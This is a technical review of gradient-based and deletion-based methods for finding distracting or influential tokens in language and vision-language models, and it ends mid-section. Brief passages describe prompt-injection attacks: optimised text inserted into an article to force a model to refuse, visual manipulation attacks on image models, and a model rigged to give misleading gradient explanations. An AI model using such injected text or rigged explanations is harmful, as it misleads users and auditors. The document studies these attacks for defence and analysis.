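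The defence reduces performance on clean images more than the paper's main text suggests. Zhang and colleagues describe "virtually no performance degradation" there on MM-Vet, a test of varied visual skills, but their appendix gives scores of 62.3 for Qwen2-VL-7B without the defence and 56.8 with it. On HR-Bench-4K, which tests recognition of tiny objects in large images, accuracy falls from 67.6% to 61.8%. Both are relative losses of about 9%, and since most images contain no attack, users would usually lose performance without gaining protection. Zhang and colleagues reasonably point out that the defence affects tiny objects no more than other content.

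The main alternative, DiffPure, cleans the image itself with a separate image-generating model. It stopped every VMA attack but often damaged text in the image. When asked for the total price of two bottles of wine, the model reading the image gave $233.98 after DiffPure and the correct $249.98 after GTM. Each reply took 3.5 seconds with GTM, compared with 7.2 with DiffPure and 3.3 without a defence.

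### Rebalancing the image and the text

A model can also give a wrong answer because the image has too little influence on its output. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies models that describe objects that aren't there. Its method, GACD, uses gradients to measure how much the image, the prompt and the earlier output each influence the next token, then changes the output logits without editing the embeddings.

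The method scores each input token by taking the gradient of the next output token's logit with respect to that input token and summing the absolute values of the gradient's components. It then adds up the scores within each of the three groups. The scores are unsigned, so they don't show whether a token raises or lowers the logit, and groups with more tokens tend to have larger totals.

GACD then runs the model again with most or all of the image tokens left out. If $z$ are the logits from the full input and $z'$ those from the reduced one, the adjusted logits are

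$$\hat z = (1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\, z'$$

This raises the tokens that the omitted part of the image supports. The method chooses $\alpha$ so that the influence of the image matches that of the prompt or the earlier output, whichever is larger. For example, suppose the image has an influence of 40 and the prompt 60, and the prompt's influence is 70 when the image is absent. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{60-40}{40+70-60} = 0.4$$

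The adjusted influence of the image is $1.4 \times 40 = 56$, and that of the prompt is $1.4 \times 60 - 0.4 \times 70 = 56$. Both figures are approximate, because the size of the difference between two gradients isn't generally the difference between their sizes.

For nouns, the reduced input keeps the image tokens most responsible for objects already mentioned. In one example, mPLUG-Owl2 describes a pile of trash with white chairs and adds a dining table that isn't there. GACD replaces the table with blue bags. Suppose the logits are 5.0 for "table" and 4.8 for "bags", and that with only the chair's image token they are 5.5 and 3.0. With $\alpha = 0.4$, "table" falls to 4.8 and "bags" rises to 5.52, so the model writes "bags".

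This step is used because a chair's image token may also lead the model to mention a table. Wang and colleagues tested for this on 200 images that contained either a chair or a table but not both. The model mentioned the missing object in 23.5% of them, and in 31.9% of those cases the same image token had the most influence on both words. About two thirds of the errors did not show this pattern.

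### What the rebalancing improved

On POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects are in an image, GACD raised accuracy on the hardest ones from 72.5% to 84.2% for mPLUG-Owl2 and from 80.9% to 83.5% for LLaVA-1.5. It made no difference for InternVL2, in which the image already had more than half of the total influence.

Part of GACD's improvement on image captions comes from stopping earlier, since it ends a description when the image's share of the influence falls below a threshold. The next table shows the effects of this rule and of the rebalancing separately.

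| Model and method | Captions with invented objects (%) | Real objects mentioned (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5** | 48.8 | 78.6 | 99.8 |
| Rebalancing | 46.2 | 79.4 | 95.5 |
| Rebalancing and stopping | 41.0 | 77.3 | 85.0 |
| **InstructBLIP** | 57.8 | 73.6 | 101.3 |
| Rebalancing | 53.2 | 74.6 | 105.7 |
| Rebalancing and stopping | 47.4 | 72.3 | 93.9 |
| **mPLUG-Owl2** | 59.2 | 75.8 | 105.3 |
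| Rebalancing | 52.3 | 78.0 | 95.5 |
| Rebalancing and stopping | 45.0 | 74.9 | 83.5 |

Rebalancing is a modest improvement, since it reduces invented objects and slightly increases the number of real ones mentioned. The stopping rule accounts for between half and two thirds of the total reduction. According to the supplement, the rule shortens LLaVA-1.5's captions by only 0.7 tokens on average, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 95.5 to 85.0 in the table.

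The threshold ranges from 2.5% for mPLUG-Owl2 to 25% for InstructBLIP. Wang and colleagues used a small calibration set to find a suitable range for each model, then searched within it on the MSCOCO caption subset. The scores at the chosen thresholds are identical to the main caption results, so those results probably overstate how well the rule would work on new images.

Increasing the image's influence doesn't help on every task. On MMBench, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 68.5 to 73.2 on coarse perception but fell from 69.6 to 62.6 on details of single objects, and its overall score fell from 62.3 to 61.8. The method also about doubles the running time, from 191 to 385 milliseconds per question.

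### Steering with vectors built from token scores

GrAInS, which Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GrAInS*, designed for both text and images, uses gradients only during preparation. It starts with an input $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$. The target is contrastive, the difference between their log-probabilities:

$$f(x) = \log P(y^+ \mid x) - \log P(y^- \mid x)$$

On TruthfulQA, for instance, $y^+$ is a true answer and $y^-$ a misleading one. Integrated gradients gives each token a signed score, which is positive if the token pushes the model towards the better answer and negative if it pushes the model towards the worse one.

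The preparation has three steps:

1. Replace the tokens with the highest positive scores by a neutral baseline and record how the activations at the last position change in each layer. Do the same for the tokens with the most negative scores. The method uses three tokens of each kind for text models and 20 for vision-language models.
2. Repeat this for 50 examples and find the main direction of change for each kind of token in each layer.
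3. Subtract the direction for the negative tokens from that for the positive tokens to get one steering vector per layer.

At inference, GrAInS adds a multiple of each layer's vector to that layer's activations at every position, then rescales them to their original length. It computes no new scores, so it can't identify a distractor in a new prompt. Nguyen and colleagues criticise earlier methods for applying the same change to every token, but GrAInS also does this at inference.

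The first step includes a test of an embedding edit on TruthfulQA. In two text models, replacing the tokens with the most negative scores considerably increased the preference for the better answer, and replacing those with the most positive scores reduced it. This is encouraging evidence for signed scores, although computing them required both answers.

### Which scores make better steering vectors

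Nguyen and colleagues also built vectors from tokens they chose in other ways. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on tests of truthfulness, recognition of toxic text and faithfulness to a given context.

| Choice of tokens | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2 | 48.1 | 68.0 | 50.1 |
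| Random | 38.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
| Plain gradient | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.1 | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.4 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 59.8 |

Editing random tokens produces more than a quarter of the average gain, but choosing tokens by their scores clearly helps. It is less clear that averaging along a path is the reason. Integrated gradients multiplies by the embedding, which gives the score's sign its meaning, but the formulas for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad leave this step out. Gradient times input would have been a fairer comparison.

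Wang and colleagues found no advantage in using integrated gradients with GACD. mPLUG-Owl2's accuracy on POPE was 83.4% with integrated gradients and 84.2% with plain gradients, and each question took about 20 seconds instead of 0.4. Precise scores for individual tokens matter less in GACD because it discards signs and works mostly with group totals.

GrAInS reduced LLaVA-1.6's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 0.624 to 0.514. On Qwen2.5-VL, LoRA fine-tuning had a lower rate (0.461) than GrAInS (0.473) in Nguyen and colleagues' own table, although they claim that GrAInS had the lowest rate on all three vision-language models they tested. On SPA-VL, a safety test, LLaVA-1.6 picked the better of two answers 48.4% of the time with GrAInS and 40.2% without it. Building the vectors from both image and text tokens helped, since image tokens alone reached 46.5% and text tokens alone 44.3%.

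Damage to general ability was small. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, went from 69.3% to 69.2%, while CAA, an earlier steering method, lowered it to 51.5%. On MMMU, a similar test with images, LLaVA-1.6 fell from 35.8% to 34.9%. Without the rescaling step, however, Qwen2.5-VL dropped from 58.6% to 50.0% on MMMU. When steering fails, it usually changes the answer too little.

### Three places to intervene

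| | GTM | GACD | GrAInS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the gradient | Length of the last layer's vector before the first output token | Logit of the next token | Preferred answer against a worse one |
| What changes | Image embeddings | Output logits | Activations in every layer |
| Gradients while in use | One backward pass per reply | At every output token | None |
| Data needed beforehand | No example answers, but tests to choose the 5% share | Calibration images for the stopping threshold | 50 answer pairs, plus examples to set the strength |
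| Effect on ordinary inputs | About 9% lower scores on two benchmarks | Mixed, with some losses on fine detail | Usually under one point on broad tests |

Only GTM suppresses particular tokens in the prompt it is given. That makes it useful against new attacks, but it also explains much of the damage to clean images, because the highest-scoring tokens in an ordinary picture are often tokens the model needs. Running a detector first and masking only suspicious images would avoid most of that damage, but it would miss any attack the detector misses.

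## Whether gradient scores find the distracting tokens

A gradient score estimates how much a token influences the output, not whether the correct answer depends on it. Some irrelevant tokens, such as a stray full stop, have almost no influence and so do no harm. A distractor is also irrelevant, but it can influence the output as strongly as a critical token. A critical token can even have a low score if the model makes little use of it.

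All four cases can occur in the Greece prompt, where "Japan is in Asia." comes before "Greece is located on the continent of". The numbers here are invented.

| Token | Needed for the answer | Gradient norm | Change in log-probability of "Europe" if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Greece" | Yes | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| "continent" | Yes | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| "Asia" | No | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Full stop | No | 0.1 | 0.0 |

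The average norm is 0.5. Context Denoising Training edits tokens below the average, so it would edit "continent" and the full stop but not "Asia". Token Highlighter edits the tokens with the highest scores, and if it selected half of these tokens, it would shrink "Greece" as well as "Asia". The last column identifies the distractor, because deleting "Asia" is the only change that makes "Europe" more probable, but computing that column requires the correct answer.

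Most of the evidence concerns whether gradient scores can distinguish influential tokens from harmless background tokens, and much less concerns whether they can distinguish distracting tokens from critical ones.

### A secret message in 10,000 tokens

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind GTM, hid a short message in a long passage of unrelated text. In their example, the message gives "Yin" as the password to the zone of Hagazin, and a question at the end asks for the password. Because the names are invented, the model is unlikely to have learned the answer in training. They varied the message's position and checked that the model answered correctly before computing any scores.

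Each method then scored every token's influence on the output "Yin", and the team rescaled the scores to sum to 1. Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total that falls on the system prompt (the general instructions at the start), the message and the question. They count everything else as irrelevant.

Two of the six existing methods in the main comparison, gradient norm and gradient times input, use gradients. Of the other four, TokenSHAP removes random sets of tokens and compares the outputs, while AtMan alters the attention scores of individual tokens. TDD converts the model's internal vectors into probabilities over the vocabulary, and AT2 combines attention weights using learned coefficients. The table gives results for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its last two columns, calculated from the hit ratios, compare the average scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens.

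| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens (%) | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens (%) | Relevant / irrelevant, 1,000 | Relevant / irrelevant, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| TDD | 13.3 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| AtMan | 20.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
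| AT2 | 20.4 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.3 | 15.4 | 10.7 | 25.2 |

At 10,000 tokens, all six existing methods put more than 94% of their total score on irrelevant text, and the two gradient methods put more than 98% there. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave similar results. On Llama 2 at 4,000 tokens, gradient times input got 1.7%, slightly worse than the 1.9% from giving every token the same score.

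### Total score and ranking

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution gets worse as prompts get longer. But the hit ratio would fall even if a method stayed equally good at telling tokens apart, because a longer prompt adds only irrelevant tokens. The row for equal scores implies that about 72 tokens are relevant at either length. If $H$ is the hit ratio and $f$ is the fraction of tokens that are relevant, the ratio of the average scores is

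$$r = \frac{H/f}{(1-H)/(1-f)}$$

For the gradient norm at 10,000 tokens, $H = 0.0117$ and $f = 0.0072$, so $r = 1.6$. On Mistral, $r$ is higher at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000 for every method except equal scoring, where it is always 1. The growing share of score on irrelevant text therefore comes mainly from the growing number of irrelevant tokens. On Llama 2, however, $r$ for the gradient norm falls from 1.6 at 1,000 tokens to 1.2 at 4,000, which is close to the longest prompt that model accepts.

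An editing method needs a good ranking of tokens, but the total score can be misleading about ranking quality. Suppose all 72 relevant tokens score 1 and the other 9,928 score 0.04 each. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two groups perfectly, yet the hit ratio would be only 15%.

This partly reconciles the test with Tang and colleagues' claim that the IG score is good at detection. They averaged scores per token instead of adding them up, and when they used the gradient norm, they looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens. Even so, an average ratio of 1.6 is low. It could mean that "Yin" scores 46 times as much as the background while the other 71 relevant tokens don't stand out, so the top of the ranking would be right. It could also mean that all 72 score slightly above a noisy background, which would be nearly useless for choosing tokens. The hit ratio can't distinguish these cases.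 It also counts the whole system prompt as relevant, although an instruction to keep the response short has little to do with the password.

A more basic problem is that the test assumes the unrelated text has no causal influence on the output. The check before scoring shows only that the model gave the right answer. If deleting the passage would raise the probability of "Yin" from 90% to 99%, an accurate score should show that the passage influenced the model. The test may therefore count some real distraction as error.

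Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that depends only on the ranking. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from prompts in a LongBench question-answering dataset and measured accuracy with the remaining tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, in percent.

| Scores used to choose deletions | Half deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Gradient norm | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 |
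| Gradient times input | 79.3 | 41.2 | 9.8 |
| AT2 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 |

When half the prompt is deleted, ranking tokens by gradient norm gives accuracy within about two points of the best method. It does much worse when only one token in 20 is kept. Gradient norms can therefore find much of the text the model can do without, but they are poor at picking out the few tokens it needs most. The comparison starts at 10% deletion and gives no accuracy for the full prompt, so it can't show whether deleting tokens improved any answers.

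Neither this test nor the one by Tang and colleagues shows that a score finds misleading text. The Hagazin passage contains no rival password. The BABILong prompts contain interference facts, but the gradients pick out both these and the supporting facts.

### Optimising the attention instead

Attention Bias Optimization came from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues put three contradictory messages in one prompt, with the passwords "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model initially gave "Yin" the highest probability. They then added a bias to the attention scores of the second message, and as the bias grew, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to 40% and overtook that of "Yin".

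The method turns this around by searching for the biases that best support a chosen output. Each token gets one number $\alpha_i$, which the method adds to that token's attention scores in every head and layer. It then minimises

$$-\log p_\alpha(y) + \lambda \sum_i \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i}}$$

where $p_\alpha(y)$ is the probability of the target output $y$ with the biases in place. In a single head, a bias of 1 raises an attention weight of 0.05 to 0.125. The second term makes high biases costly, so a token should end up with one only if extra attention to it makes the target more probable. The learned biases serve as the scores.

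The search also uses gradients, but it takes 50 to 200 steps instead of relying on a single first-order estimate at the original prompt, which may explain why it ranks tokens better. It needs far more compute than one backward pass, and the scores vary between runs, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. At 10,000 tokens, about 85% of its total score still falls on irrelevant text.

In one application, they used a list of toxic words as targets, found the tokens that contributed most to those words and replaced these tokens with spaces. The average toxicity of Mistral's continuations fell from 0.53 to 0.24, compared with 0.28 when AT2 chose the tokens. The unwanted output is known in advance here, as it is for Token Highlighter. They didn't compare against gradient norm, gradient times input or random replacement in this application.

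The first message should get high biases if the target is "Yin", and the second if the target is "Vin", so someone still has to decide which answer is right.

### Gradients compared with deletion

The most direct way to measure the influence of text is to delete it and see how the output changes. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for whole sentences. It takes a response the model has already given, removes each sentence of the context with probability one half, and measures the probability $p$ of the same response. After repeating this 32 times or more, it fits a linear model that predicts the response's logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, from the sentences present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

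In an invented example, the response's logit is 3 with sentences A and B both present, −1 with only B, 3.5 with only A and −0.5 with neither. The linear model fits these values exactly, with a coefficient of 4 for A and −0.5 for B. The response depends on A, while B makes it slightly less likely. A gradient norm can't be negative, so using it as the score would count both sentences as support.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared methods by deleting the sentences with the highest scores and measuring how far the log-probability of the response fell. They also tested how well each method predicted the effects of random deletions. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat the gradient norm and the other baselines across models and datasets. Gradient times input was less effective than the gradient norm.

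The comparison favours ContextCite, because it learns from hard removal, the same operation the test uses. The test is still reasonable here, because hard removal is one of the edits such scores are supposed to guide. The gradient baseline also sums the token norms in each sentence, which favours long sentences. An irrelevant sentence of 40 tokens with a norm of 1 each scores 40, more than the 30 for a critical sentence of 10 tokens with a norm of 3 each.

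The method requires at least 32 extra runs of the model for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2 to avoid these runs. Some attention heads are much better indicators than others of which text the model is using, so AT2 learns a coefficient for each head. Training requires about 64,000 runs of the model, from 32 deletions on each of 2,000 examples. After training, a token's score is the sum of the attention it receives, weighted by these coefficients.

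AT2 beat both the gradient norm and a plain average of attention weights, and performed about as well as fitting a new linear model to many deletions for each response. It was more than eight times faster than a backward pass. The plain average was much less reliable. In the ContextCite tests, it came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

Some evidence favors gradients. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Serrano and Smith, who found that gradients predict the effect of setting an attention weight to zero better than the attention weights themselves do. That effect is closer to what the IG score estimates than to the effect of deleting a sentence.

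### Influence without a verdict

ContextCite distinguishes text that causes a response from text that supports it. If a model makes a false claim because it misread a sentence, the sentence caused the claim but doesn't support it. An influence score should find that sentence, and someone can then check whether it supports the claim.

Such scores are well suited to finding injected instructions, because the injected text causes the unwanted response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. But the top-ranked text is not always the attack. In one example, they inserted optimised text into an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. ContextCite gave the top rank to a sentence from the original article about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused to summarise the article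 without the inserted text, so that sentence was a real cause of the refusal.

### Pruning a prompt after a first answer

Scores can also guide deletions when nobody knows the correct answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had the model answer once, scored the context sentences for their influence on that answer, and kept only the highest-scoring ones. The model answered again from the shorter prompt. Answer quality improved on both HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two passages, and Natural Questions, which uses Wikipedia articles.

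Keeping the sources of a wrong answer can lead to a better one. The proposed explanation is that a model can fail in two ways. It may rely on the wrong sentences, in which case the pruning keeps the error. Or it may find the right sentences but misread them because of the surrounding text, in which case removing that text can help. The improvement suggests that the second failure sometimes occurs.

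Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with AT2 on 4,000 HotpotQA questions. Pruning to the highest-scoring passages gave better answers than the full prompt, and AT2's scores helped more than scores from 32 deletions or from average attention. Scoring added less than one run of the model, not counting the run needed to answer again. Giving the model only the two passages it needed also produced much better answers than the full prompt.

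These experiments support removing text with low influence, at least when the model has found the right evidence. They don't show that a gradient score would identify that text well enough, because neither pruning experiment used one.

### Repeated facts can hide one another

The softmax can also make gradients miss influential text. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that gives most of its attention to several tokens carrying the same information. If one token's attention score falls, the softmax moves the weight to the others, and the output hardly changes.

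Suppose that a prompt contains the same fact twice. Each copy gets an attention weight of 0.5 and an unrelated token gets zero. Let the output $z$ be the weighted sum of the values 1, 1 and 0, so $z = 1$. The derivative with respect to an attention score $s_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = a_j\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} - \sum_k a_k\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_k}\right)$$

For either copy this is $0.5 \times (1 - 1) = 0$. That is correct for a change to one copy, because the other takes over its weight. Removing both copies, however, reduces the output to 0. A method that deleted every low-scoring token could therefore delete both copies of a critical fact. A search for high scores could likewise miss a repeated distractor.

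The IG score doesn't have this particular problem. With $z$ in place of the loss, the score would be $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ for each copy, because it holds the other weights fixed. The gradient norm of a whole embedding would keep the part of the gradient that passes through the value vector but lose the part that passes through the key. Tang and colleagues rely on the part through the key when they substitute the gradient norm for the IG score.

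Random deletion works well with two copies. If each copy is present half the time, a linear model fitted to $z$ gives each a coefficient of 0.5. With ten copies, each coefficient falls to about 0.002, because a copy makes a difference only when all the others are missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise expect their linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information.

To address this, GIM divides all the attention scores by 2 and recomputes the softmax during the backward pass, which spreads the weights more evenly without changing the model's output. With scores of 3 and 3 for the two copies and 0 for another token, the formula gives 0.012 for each copy with the original weights and 0.045 with the flatter ones.

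Edin and colleagues also treat the scale factor in each normalisation step as a constant when they compute gradients. This changes the result of gradient times input. For example, let $f(x) = x_1/\lVert x \rVert$ with $x = (3, 4)$, so $f = 0.6$. The gradient is $(0.128, -0.096)$, and its dot product with $x$ is zero because scaling $x$ by a positive number doesn't change $f$. If the length is treated as a constant 5, the gradient is $(0.2, 0)$ and the dot product is 0.6. In models that normalise before the attention heads, ordinary gradient times input misses this kind of contribution from an embedding to the first layer.

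A third change divides gradients by 2 wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities. Edin and colleagues tested the combined method, GIM, by replacing the highest-scoring tokens with spaces and measuring how much the output fell. A larger fall indicates a better ranking. For Llama-3.1-8B on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the result was 0.46 with gradient times input, 0.50 with integrated gradients and 0.69 with GIM. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the results were 0.39, 0.40 and 0.60.

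The way a method computes its gradients clearly affects which tokens it finds. It is less certain that correcting for repeated information is the reason. The other two changes already improved the rankings substantially, and the softmax change sometimes made them worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that changing the temperature has several effects and that they couldn't isolate the correction for repeated information.

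### Large gradients without better answers

Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*, studied masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in mask tokens instead of always predicting the next word. They gave two such models, LLaDA and Dream, 10 examples of a task, such as picking the adjective from three words. They added 40 examples of a different task as distractors and varied where the 10 useful examples appeared.

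Accuracy was highest with the useful examples just before the question and fell steadily as they moved further away. Gradient norms, however, were high both near the question and at the start of the prompt. So the models' predictions were sensitive to text at the start, even though useful examples helped least there.

The comparison is rough because the gradient test mixed the two kinds of example at random. On average, four out of five examples at any position were distractors, so the high norms at the start may partly reflect the models' response to distractors.

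Tokens with no content can also lower accuracy. When Piskorz and colleagues added extra mask tokens after the question, LLaDA's accuracy on the first mask fell steadily, even though they ignored its predictions for the others. Dream was more robust, but its two versions still lost 6 and 8 points of accuracy with about 20 added masks.

Two models can make nearly the same predictions but have very different gradients. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues merged a language classifier with a second network that barely changed the classifier's predictions but dominated the merged model's gradients. They trained the second network to direct those gradients at unimportant words such as "the" and "of", and gradient-based tools then ranked these words as highly important.

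This is possible because a function's gradient can change a lot while its output barely changes. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to a function of one variable changes its output by at most 0.001 but its gradient by up to 10. The demonstration required control over the model's weights, so it doesn't imply that ordinary models have such misleading gradients. But it does show that a model can predict accurately without having informative gradients, so anyone relying on gradient scores for a new model should check them by deleting some of the selected tokens.

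## Whether less attention to distractors gives better answers

Even a score that identified every distractor would be useful only if editing those tokens improved the answers. The usual reasoning is that a distractor draws attention, this attention causes the error, and reducing it corrects the answer. Measuring attention can confirm only the first step. Testing the other two requires changing the attention, or the information it carries, and then counting the right and wrong answers.

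### Attention in right and wrong answers

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to questions from 11 datasets on retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They used random documents, random chat histories and "hard negatives", which a language model wrote to fit each question without helping to answer it. The table gives average scores for four of the seven models.

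| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The losses are large, but the averages exaggerate some of them because they are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down. The 81% fall in the bottom row comes largely from one tool-use task, where the score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. That model's ordinary average falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%.

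Lee and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3-4B-Thinking on simple arithmetic questions with irrelevant probabilities added. The model gave far more attention to the added text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the usual reasoning, but they didn't change the attention, so the error may have come first. The model writes out its working before it answers, and once it has used an irrelevant number, it probably has to attend to that number to continue. The wording of the distractor could also cause both the error and the extra attention. In a separate analysis, accuracy fell as distractors became more similar to the question, and similar text may also attract more attention.

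### Moving attention to the relevant document

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) changed a model's attention in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. For each of the model's 672 attention heads, they measured the share of attention that went to the relevant document while the model wrote its answer. They call the heads with the largest shares contextual heads.

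The next table shows the top head. It covers only questions that the model could answer from the relevant document alone.

| Attention from the top head to | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant document | 0.290 | 0.106 |
| The 19 irrelevant documents together | 0.437 | 0.612 |
| The irrelevant document with the most attention | 0.125 | 0.202 |
| The start of the prompt | 0.114 | 0.093 |

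The start of the prompt acts as an attention sink, a place where a head puts attention that it doesn't need elsewhere.

Zhu and colleagues used the labels to change these weights. They raised the relevant document's total weight in a head from $\pi$ to $\pi^\tau$, with $\tau$ below 1, and shrank all other weights so that the total stayed at 1. For the wrong answers in the table, $\tau = 0.1$ would raise the document's weight from 0.106 to 0.80. Applying this to the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%. Cutting the document's weight in those heads to almost nothing lowered accuracy to 32.0%, close to the 27.6% the model scored without the document. In a test with $\tau = 0.3$, raising the weight in fewer than 20 random heads changed accuracy by less than 0.3%.

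This is strong evidence that attention in a few heads affects the answers, but weaker evidence about distractors, because the change both raises attention to the relevant document and lowers attention to everything else. The best accuracy exceeds the 84.7% that the model reached with no irrelevant documents, so some of the gain must come from increased attention to the relevant document rather than from removing distraction.

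A user doesn't have the labels, so Zhu and colleagues also trained two vectors per head, called focus directions, that increase attention to the relevant document. At inference, they add $\alpha$ times these vectors to all of the head's queries and keys. With $\alpha = 0.3$ in 20 heads, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to the accuracy the model reaches when given only the relevant document. In a poster, Zhu and colleagues report scores of 64.5 when they added the vectors, 59.4 for the original model and 47.2 when they subtracted them.

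The extra attention came mainly from the sink. The answers improved even though attention to the irrelevant documents did not fall and sometimes rose slightly.

An embedding edit would have to produce a similar shift in heads that are mostly in layers 8 to 18 of 28. Renormalizing the softmax accounts for only part of that shift. Over all questions, the top head puts 0.209 of its attention on the relevant document and 0.516 on the irrelevant ones. Masking the irrelevant documents in that head would raise the relevant document's share to $0.209 / (1 - 0.516) = 0.43$, but the measured share is 0.555 when the prompt contains only the relevant document. The rest of the increase must come from changes in queries, keys and positions, which an edit at the first layer could cause but can't control directly.

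### Words that gain probability by appearing in the prompt

Attention can also make a model more likely to output the distractor itself. Niu and colleagues tested this effect, called contextual entrainment, with related facts, unrelated facts, single random words and false statements. In every case, the word that had appeared in the context became more probable. For example, placing "Promotion" before a question about fruit raised the probability of "Promotion" in the output. False statements had a larger effect than true ones.

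In most of the models, the correct answer's logit fell slightly after unrelated facts or random words but rose after related facts. For example, Llama-3.1-8B continues "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia and Russian comes before the prompt, the model's top answer becomes "Spanish". Removing that sentence because it isn't about Argentina would make the answer worse.

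Niu and colleagues searched for the heads responsible by giving every head in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch. They used gradient descent to find a small set of heads whose removal most increased the correct answer's logit relative to the distractor's. They found 36 such heads for country capitals. The table shows the results on facts they had not used in the search.

| | All heads, no context | All heads, with context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, with context |
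|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct answer | 19.5 | 20.7 | 19.5 | 21.2 |
| Logit of the distractor | 8.8 | 13.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Average rank of the distractor | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

Switching off the heads lowered performance by only 0.2 to 3 percentage points on simple tasks such as spelling correction and translation. The average rank of the correct answer was 1.00 in all four columns, so there were essentially no errors to fix, even though the distractor had gained a lot of probability. Switching off a head also removes its entire output, including information from useful tokens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attending to the distractor.

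The 36 heads are specific to capitals, and searches on other relations found sets of 30 to 110 heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, asked how separate these sets are. They used 19 relations, such as countries and capitals or animals and their classes, with prompts like "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the distractor. If the margin is 5 without the first sentence, 1 with it, and 4 after some heads are turned off, the recovery is $(4-1)/(5-1) = 0.75$.

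| 80 heads switched off in Llama-3.1-8B | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found by searching all relations together | 1.46 |
| Found by searching the tested relation | 1.40 |
| Found by searching similar relations, without the shared heads | 0.96 |
| Heads that the searches rarely selected | 0.08 |

Of the 80 heads in the top row, 75 also appeared in at least one search on a single relation. Much of the apparent specialisation therefore comes from different searches selecting different parts of a shared group. The shared set also harmed performance on ordinary factual questions less than sets found on one relation did.

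A recovery above 1 means that the margin ended up higher than it was without the distractor. Zheng and Shi include a prompt if the distractor lowers the margin by at least 0.5, even if the correct answer stays ahead, so high recovery doesn't mean that wrong answers became right.

An embedding edit can reduce entrainment only if it stops these heads from copying the distractor's identity to the last position. After a small gradient step, the embedding of "Asia" may still be much closer to its original value than to any other word's embedding, so the heads could still copy it. Deleting the word removes the source they copy from. But an edit that weakened entrainment for every token would also harm correct answers that appear in the prompt.

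### Attention on the right item, but a wrong answer

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) studied a task in which attention and errors do not vary together. In the N-back task, a model reads a series of letters and decides whether each matches the letter N places earlier. If N = 2 and the series is "r, t, k, r", the model should compare the final "r" with "t" and answer "no match". The earlier "r" is a lure, a matching letter in the wrong place.

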